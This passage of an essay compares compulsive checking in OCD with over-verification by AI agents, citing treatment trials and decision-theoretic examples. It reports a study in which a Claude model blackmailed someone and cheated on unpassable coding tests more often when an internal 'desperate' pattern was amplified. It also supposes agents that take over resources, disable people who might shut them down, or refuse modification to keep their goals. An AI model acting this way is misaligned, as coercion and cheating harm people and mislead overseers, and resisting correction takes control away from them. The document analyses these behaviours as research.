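Two language models coded the audit's 43 studies and classified 41 of them the same way, but no human coder has checked their work. The search also missed some relevant machine-learning research. An unmet criterion usually means that nobody ran the necessary test, so the audit doesn't show that machines lack human-like processes.

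Prasad's study is strongest on what caused the checking. Programs trained without the bonus provide a comparison, and most of those trained with it could still reach the goal, so the bonus changed their tendencies rather than their abilities. The programs had never read any text, so they couldn't have imitated descriptions of OCD. But the study doesn't rule out the simplest alternative, that they had learned to collect the bonus. It also doesn't test the theory of declining reassurance against rival theories of checking. Prasad calls the results "computational analogies, not clinical equivalences", which seems right.

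The belief study doesn't model a disorder and wasn't meant to. It does show that training changed the models, because the researchers could compare them with the originals. The researchers also found that the models improved mainly by becoming better at acting on what they had written about the evidence. The trained models didn't choose more informative steps, and what they wrote wasn't consistently more accurate. But the researchers didn't run a told copy or compare theories of OCD. Their results are evidence that a machine's actions can fail to match its confidence, but don't show whether the same process causes this mismatch in people.

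Schulz and Scheuber describe an outcome devaluation test for machines that could get closer to an answer. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, then make one of the rewards worthless.

If the problem is weak goal-directed control, both copies should keep responding for the devalued reward, and both should have learned less about which response earns which reward. If the problem is excess habit, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and what it learned about the rewards should be intact. Silencing the pathway from cue to response should restore sensible behaviour if the problem is excess habit, but not if it is weak goal-directed control.

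Nobody has run this experiment. It requires an agent in which researchers can tell the habit pathway apart from the goal-directed one, and current systems rarely allow that. The experiment also does not test the theory of a missing stop signal. Testing that theory would require an agent that has finished a task and then takes precautions against having made a mistake.

### Patterns that resemble emotions

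A machine that shared part of the computation behind compulsive checking might still feel nothing. The most detailed recent evidence about something like emotion in a machine comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model.

The researchers had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, such as calm and desperation. They recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they could look for when the model processed other texts. They could also strengthen or weaken the pattern and observe how the model behaved.

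In a simulated office, the model blackmailed someone 22% of the time. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate to 72%, while strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers weakened the desperate pattern and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. In one example, the model cheated even though its writing showed no sign of desperation. The patterns therefore affect behaviour and aren't just a by-product of emotional language.

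The "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" patterns also became active when the model repeatedly checked its answers in a long passage of reasoning. In one transcript, it wrote that its "absolutely final" answer was 22 words, then wrote that it wanted to look again. In a programming task, the "desperate" pattern weakened when the tests passed, partly returned while the model ran them again to make sure, and weakened again as the model finished.

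A passage full of second thoughts would probably activate an "unsettled" pattern whether or not the pattern had caused them, so its activation doesn't establish that the model checks out of unease that lifts when the job is done. Experiments that changed such patterns directly, in tests of preferences, blackmail, cheating and flattery, show that the patterns can influence what the model does, but not that any of them makes it check again.

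Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model has subjective experience. They think it acquired the underlying patterns mainly by learning to predict text about people. The same patterns represent the emotions of a user, a fictional character, or the assistant that the model plays, so an active "afraid" pattern could represent the fear of any of them.

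The patterns also seem to follow whatever matters to the next few words, whereas the human motive to take precautions persists. However, a language model can reactivate the same pattern by referring back to earlier text, which might affect its behaviour much as a persistent motive would. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have missed a more persistent state.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. A frightened person's attention narrows, their decisions speed up and they become readier to flee, and these changes last as long as the episode does. Goldenberg and Gross see no such reorganisation in Claude, and suggest that the patterns represent ideas about emotions. Their account of emotion doesn't require a body, or even conscious feeling. They argue that a threatened group of people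 can show the relevant changes collectively, and that a language model might in principle show them too.

Their objection is persuasive on attention and speed, which the experiments didn't measure. It is weaker on motivation, because strengthening a pattern greatly changed what the model would do. But the researchers imposed that change from outside, so the result doesn't show that a pattern that arose on its own would last long enough to keep the model checking.

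None of this research was on an ideal expected-utility agent, whose definition leaves open whether it feels anything. Nobody has shown that a model trained on human writing feels an urge to check, though the evidence doesn't rule it out.

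## What would stop the checking in each case?

The best-supported psychological treatment for compulsive checking, exposure and response prevention (ERP), has the patient lock the door and leave without going back. The therapist does not usually try to prove that the door is locked. ERP would be an odd treatment for someone who only lacked evidence, so its success suggests that compulsive checking is not caused only by a lack of evidence. An expected-utility agent needs different remedies, which change what it stands to gain or lose from another check.

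### Leaving without going back

*Management of obsessive-compulsive disorder in adults* (Abramowitz, Abramovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a course of 12 to 20 sessions. The therapist first explains how compulsions keep the problem going. Relief after a check rewards the checking, and the patient never finds out that the distress would have faded anyway. Checking the locks also brings burglars to mind, which gives the patient more to worry about.

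The patient and therapist then rank feared situations by how much distress they cause. In the 12-session version used in *Randomized trial of the efficacy of trial-based cognitive therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the patient faces an easier situation for up to an hour without performing a compulsion, repeats the exercise as homework, and later moves on to harder situations. Someone who checks doors might begin with the door of a garden shed and eventually lock the front door once and drive to work.

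Elsner, Jacobi and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, followed 110 patients who rated their distress every three minutes during their first exposure exercise, which lasted 45 minutes. Those whose distress fell further during the exercise had improved more after 20 sessions, and a mismatch between the distress they expected and the distress they felt predicted remission. This doesn't prove that either process caused the improvement, since people who are about to get better may also calm down faster. The researchers deliberately didn't test whether the feared event had happened because, they write, many patients already know it is unlikely, and going home to see whether the house is on fire closely resembles a compulsion.

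Some patients improve even when no experience could disprove their fear. Berg, Webler and colleagues (2024), in *Extinction and beyond*, report successfully treating people who fear that blasphemous thoughts will send them to hell, though this is based on clinical experience rather than a trial. The patient listens repeatedly to a recording about being damned, without saying the prayer they normally use to ward off damnation. The therapist also suggests a kinder interpretation of the thoughts, so the patient does learn something, but gets no evidence about the afterlife.

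If someone treated Bostrom's AI this way and kept it from recounting for 45 minutes, its doubt about the paperclips would be the same afterwards, and it would go back to counting. The agent at the door would learn only a little from an uneventful day, because on most days no burglar comes even if the door is open. Patients who complete ERP generally stay better for months, so something has changed besides the evidence about one lock. They may be less afraid, and they may also trust their memory more once repeated checks stop blurring it.

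### How well treatment works, and what that proves

A meta-analysis of 30 studies with 1,793 patients, by Abramowitz and colleagues, found that exposure and response prevention (ERP) had an effect size of 0.97 compared with placebo conditions and 0.37 compared with active treatments such as stress management. An effect size here is the difference between group averages divided by the typical spread of patients' scores. In one recent trial, 28 patients averaged 25.3 before treatment, 11.4 after it and 10.9 six months later on the Yale-Brown scale, which measures the severity of OCD from 0 to 40.

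About 20% of patients don't respond, by the same review's estimate. A less favourable meta-analysis, cited in *Effects of Group‐Based CBT/ERP and ACT on Emotion Dysregulation, Sleep, Anxiety Sensitivity*, put the response rate at 65% and the rate of clinically significant change at 50%, though studies defined these differently. Laws, Pellegrini and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Inflating Impact of Waiting-List Controls on Effect Size Estimates* that comparing treated patients with people on a waiting list exaggerates the benefit.

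The usual drugs for OCD are antidepressants called selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs). *Influence of study characteristics, methodological rigour and publication bias* (Cohen, Zantvoord and colleagues, 2024) pooled 21 placebo-controlled trials of SSRIs and the older drug clomipramine, with 4,102 participants. The drugs together had an effect size of 0.59, or 4.2 points on the Yale-Brown scale, and SSRIs alone had an effect size of 0.47. The true effects may be smaller, because the researchers found signs of publication bias and judged only four trials to be at low risk of bias.

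The figures 0.47 and 0.97 aren't directly comparable because one comes from a comparison with a sugar pill and the other from a comparison with a placebo therapy. Studies of combined treatment are more useful. Adding medication to ERP improved scores by a negligible 0.08 points, according to a meta-analysis that Abramowitz and colleagues cite, while patients who had ERP and medication did 6.6 points better than patients who had medication alone.

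What ends a behaviour is only weak evidence of what caused it. Abramowitz and colleagues make this point about SSRIs, whose success is the main support for the theory that OCD involves a fault in the serotonin system. The same point applies to therapy. In a trial of 197 patients, inference-based therapy, which treats obsessional doubt as bad reasoning, lowered symptom scores by 7.97 points, compared with 10.02 for ERP, a difference that chance could explain. In another trial, inference-based therapy, cognitive therapy and mindfulness training all lowered scores by between 10 and 12 points. When treatments based on different theories work about equally well, the success of one does little to support its theory.

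*A Multimodal Treatment Approach Combining Multi-Target rTMS*, a September 2026 case report of two patients, describes something close to an artificial stop signal. The patients made one planned check, gave themselves the verbal cue "END", and then stopped checking, however doubtful they still felt. The idea is appealing if checkers lack a sense of completion, but the patients were also having magnetic brain stimulation twice a day, so the report can't show what the cue contributed.

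### Why reassurance wears off

Asking a partner "Did I lock it?" lets someone check without walking back. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) describe such reassurance seeking as working much like compulsive checking, with the added appeal that it can pass responsibility for any harm to someone else.

In *Reassuringly calm* (Salkovskis and Kobori, 2015), 153 people with OCD, 50 with panic disorder and 52 healthy people rated how they felt after seeking reassurance. Both patient groups reported short-term relief, followed by a return of the discomfort and of the urge to ask again. The healthy people reported no significant return of either. These ratings depend on memory, and the pattern is not specific to OCD.

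If the partner's answer cuts an ideal agent's doubt tenfold, the doubt stays at that lower level until something happens to the door. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* gives the usual explanation for why doubt returns in people: reassurance prevents them from discovering that nothing terrible would have happened without it, so they feel just as dependent on it the next time.

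Refusing to answer someone who asks for reassurance can cause great distress. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare it to turning off the water while someone is washing compulsively. They are interested in whether families could instead offer support, which would help the person cope with the fear without giving any information about the door. Bostrom's AI would have no use for such support. If support does reduce people's checking, those people must have wanted something besides information. So far, the evidence on this comes mostly from interviews and a pilot study.

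### A price on checks

The simplest remedy for the AI is to make each check use up something it values. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, each check uses up a millionth of that, and the AI starts with a 1% doubt that it has succeeded. If each check catches 90% of errors, the AI will stop after four checks.

If each check carries a fixed penalty, the AI could make one gigantic check instead of four small ones, so it would be better to penalize the metal, energy and land that a check uses. The penalty must also be part of the AI's own goals. If the designer only sets a budget and promises to enforce it, the AI has some reason to get around it.

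### Milk as soon as possible

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store "as soon as possible". Gallow uses the example to argue against the idea that nearly any goal would lead a very capable machine to improve itself and hoard resources. Sia has no reason to do either, because both would delay the milk.

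The forum contributor who named the over-verification problem replies that Sia would fetch the milk first and might then turn the earth into computers to confirm that it had done so. This seems right, because if Sia only imagined the delivery, the milk is already late, and the sooner Sia finds out, the sooner it can fetch some more. Gallow's more general argument still holds, though, and a different example could illustrate it. Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second.

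The contributor suggests asking for milk "in the next ten minutes" instead. The deadline helps because after ten minutes it is too late to do anything about a failure, so a check can't lead to a better choice and has no value. The contributor's own explanation is that by then Sia either has delivered the milk or hasn't, but that can't be the full reason, because it is also true of the original goal.

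Sia would have no reason to keep checking after the deadline if its goal is only that the milk arrives on time, but it would have one if it wants to know that the milk arrived on time. Training could easily produce the second goal by accident, for example if a supervisor inspects the kitchen an hour after the deadline and only then gives the reward. Sia may then have learned to care about the inspection, which is still to come when the deadline passes.

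Even with the right goal, Sia can't be certain that the ten minutes are up. Suppose there is one chance in a million that its clock is badly fast, and one in a thousand that the milk isn't there. If these are independent, there is one chance in a billion that the milk is missing and there is still time to fetch it. That is enough to justify another check if Sia loses nothing by checking. And if Sia did become certain that the deadline had passed, it would be indifferent between halting and turning the planet into computers. A deadline therefore works best when combined with a small penalty for using resources, which would solve both problems.

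A deadline also does nothing to restrain Sia in the first ten minutes. Ten minutes is probably too short for it to rebuild the planet, but if the task is to make a million paperclips today, a very capable machine has a whole day to do damage, and its goal does not depend on what happens afterward.

### A goal for every year

The contributor also proposes a recurring goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. Using the whole earth to recount this year's paperclips might set off a geological disaster, anger a Creator or provoke human resistance. Any of these would threaten next year's production, and the contributor thinks each is more likely than a miscount after thousands of recounts.

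An AI can have far more to lose than to gain by taking extreme steps to check its work. If the chance that this year's total is wrong is one in a billion, removing that doubt is worth at most a billionth of a year's success. If taking over the planet has a one-in-a-million chance of ending production for the next fifty years, the expected loss is 50,000 times that maximum gain.

A yearly goal is a fairly good way to stop endless checking, but it brings back the danger, removed by the deadline, that the AI will try to control everything. An AI that has to make paperclips next year needs to be running next year, with a supply of steel and nobody interfering. If it estimates a 1% chance that people will shut it down, the same arithmetic might favour disabling them first.

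### Goals that compete

Having several goals stops the checking only if those goals compete for the resources that checking uses. The contributor imagines an AI that wants an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch. Once it has all three, it still can't be sure they are genuine, and it has no use for the planet except to examine them. Adding a pair of shoes to the list wouldn't stop the checking, because once the AI had them, that goal wouldn't compete for resources either.

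A second goal, such as preserving biodiversity, would stop the AI's checking, because the AI would then lose something whenever it turned a forest into computers. This goal need not be strong, since the AI's remaining doubt about the watch is tiny. Competing goals are less reliable at stopping people with OCD, who may keep checking even when they are late for work.

### Five tests

Remedies like these suggest ways to tell the cases apart. In the table, "trained agent" means one with a confidence-action gap, such as a model that rechecks its answer even though it reports being sure.

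| Test | Person with OCD | Ideal expected-utility agent | Trained agent with a confidence-action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price of a check | Looks less in card games, but often carries on at home (data) | Makes fewer checks, or the same number if the rise is small (theory) | Responds only if training taught it to (theory) |
| Lower the stakes | Checks less if they also feel less responsible (theory) | Makes about one check fewer for each tenfold drop (theory) | Little change, unless training linked checking to stakes (theory) |
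| Offer one much better check | Gets little relief, or relief that fades (data) | Makes it, and then needs fewer others (theory) | May carry on with the old checks (theory) |
| Ask for stated confidence | Often low; in one small study, accurate but ignored (data) | Fits its checking, given the stakes and the price (theory) | A poor guide to what it does next (data) |
| Offer to remove the urge | Often accepts (data, mainly from people seeking treatment) | Usually refuses (theory) | Unclear (theory) |

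The middle column contains no data because nobody has an ideal agent to test. The last column has data in only one entry, which comes from Sin and colleagues' models. Those models had the opposite gap, answering while their own notes still listed several possibilities. Nobody has given all five tests to the same group of patients.

An observer who doesn't know the stakes can't conclude much from one checker who continues when checking becomes more burdensome. An ideal agent with enormous stakes would also continue, even if each check were ten times as burdensome. Stated confidence is also weak evidence, since the surgeon who read the notes was sure which kidney to remove.

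Offering a better check seems more revealing. Someone who wants to know whether the door is locked should welcome a camera that shows the bolt, and then stop walking back to try the handle. In the pill-sorting experiment, comparing the box with a correct example did little to calm the people who checked compulsively. This is roughly what we would expect if better information isn't enough, although distrust of the comparison could produce the same result.

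### The offer to remove the urge

Imagine a pill that removes the urge to go back to the door and has no other effect, so the person taking it can still check when there is a good reason to.

Many people with OCD would presumably take the offer, because the urge is ego-dystonic. The closest real equivalent is ERP, which is much less attractive because it asks people to face what they fear. Yet a meta-analysis of 21 trials, cited by Abramowitz and colleagues, found that only about 15% of adults who began ERP dropped out, and about 19% either refused to start or dropped out. However, these people had already sought treatment.

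Accepting the pill, like seeking treatment, would be evidence against the theory that compulsive checkers want certainty above all, but not against the theory that they check for relief.

Bostrom's AI has a reason to refuse the offer, because it judges the offer by its present goal and would be slightly less likely to find and correct a mistake if it stopped recounting. Gallow's results support a weak version of this. Gallow finds that even if an agent's desires are selected at random from all possible desires, rationality makes the agent more likely than not to favour choices that preserve them. Gallow thinks this bias does little to show that superintelligent machines would be catastrophic.

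The offer of a pill also makes less sense for the AI. Its checking follows from its goal, its probabilities and the options open to it, so there is no separate urge for a pill to remove. To stop the checking, a designer would have to change one of those three. Making the AI certain of its count would work, and so would making it care less about paperclips, but by the AI's current standards either change would make it worse at its job.

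Its refusal need not be firm, however, because further checking is worth very little to it once little doubt remains. It should give up the right to check if it is offered anything that protects the paperclips better, such as a reliable guard, or if fighting its designers would put the paperclips at greater risk.

Some patients would refuse the pill too. A person with poor insight who is convinced that the house will burn down unless they check may believe that taking it would get their family killed. Abramowitz and colleagues list poor insight and failure to follow the instructions among the predictors of a worse result from ERP, although the effects of insight and similar traits are small and not every study finds them. Even someone with good insight might hesitate at the last moment and wonder whether this is the one day the door is open.

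The timing of the offer therefore matters. The person who trusts their memory less after every check should take the pill at breakfast but refuse it at the car, where another trip seems worthwhile. They have foreseen a fault in their memory and want to guard against it, but they don't disown the urge in the way Sripada describes. Someone who rejects the urge even while walking back to the door could also accept treatment in a clinic, so the offer would best distinguish the two people if it were made on the way back.

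Some agents are exceptions as well. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it makes Sia want only to press the right button, and pressing the right button reverses the change. Sia has no reason to protect its present goal, because changing the goal is the best way to achieve it. In a less contrived case, an agent whose deadline has certainly passed loses nothing by giving up its checks. A designer could also give an agent extra utility that exactly offsets whatever it expects to lose from a modification.

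An agent of this last kind would let someone remove its checking but wouldn't ask them to, whereas many patients do ask, sometimes for years. An observer could tell the two apart by charging a small amount for the pill. The indifferent agent would decline it, while a patient who wants to be rid of the urge would probably still pay.

With a trained agent, the answer is hard to interpret. A language model might write that it would love to stop double-checking because people write such things. A better test would be to give the model a setting that turns off the extra checks, tell it accurately what the setting does, and see whether it uses it. If it turned the checks off when they were useless and left them on when they caught mistakes, that would suggest it was choosing based on whether they worked. If it wrote that the checks were useless but kept running them with the setting available,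 the same mismatch between its words and actions would remain, and the observer still wouldn't know whether it wanted to stop.
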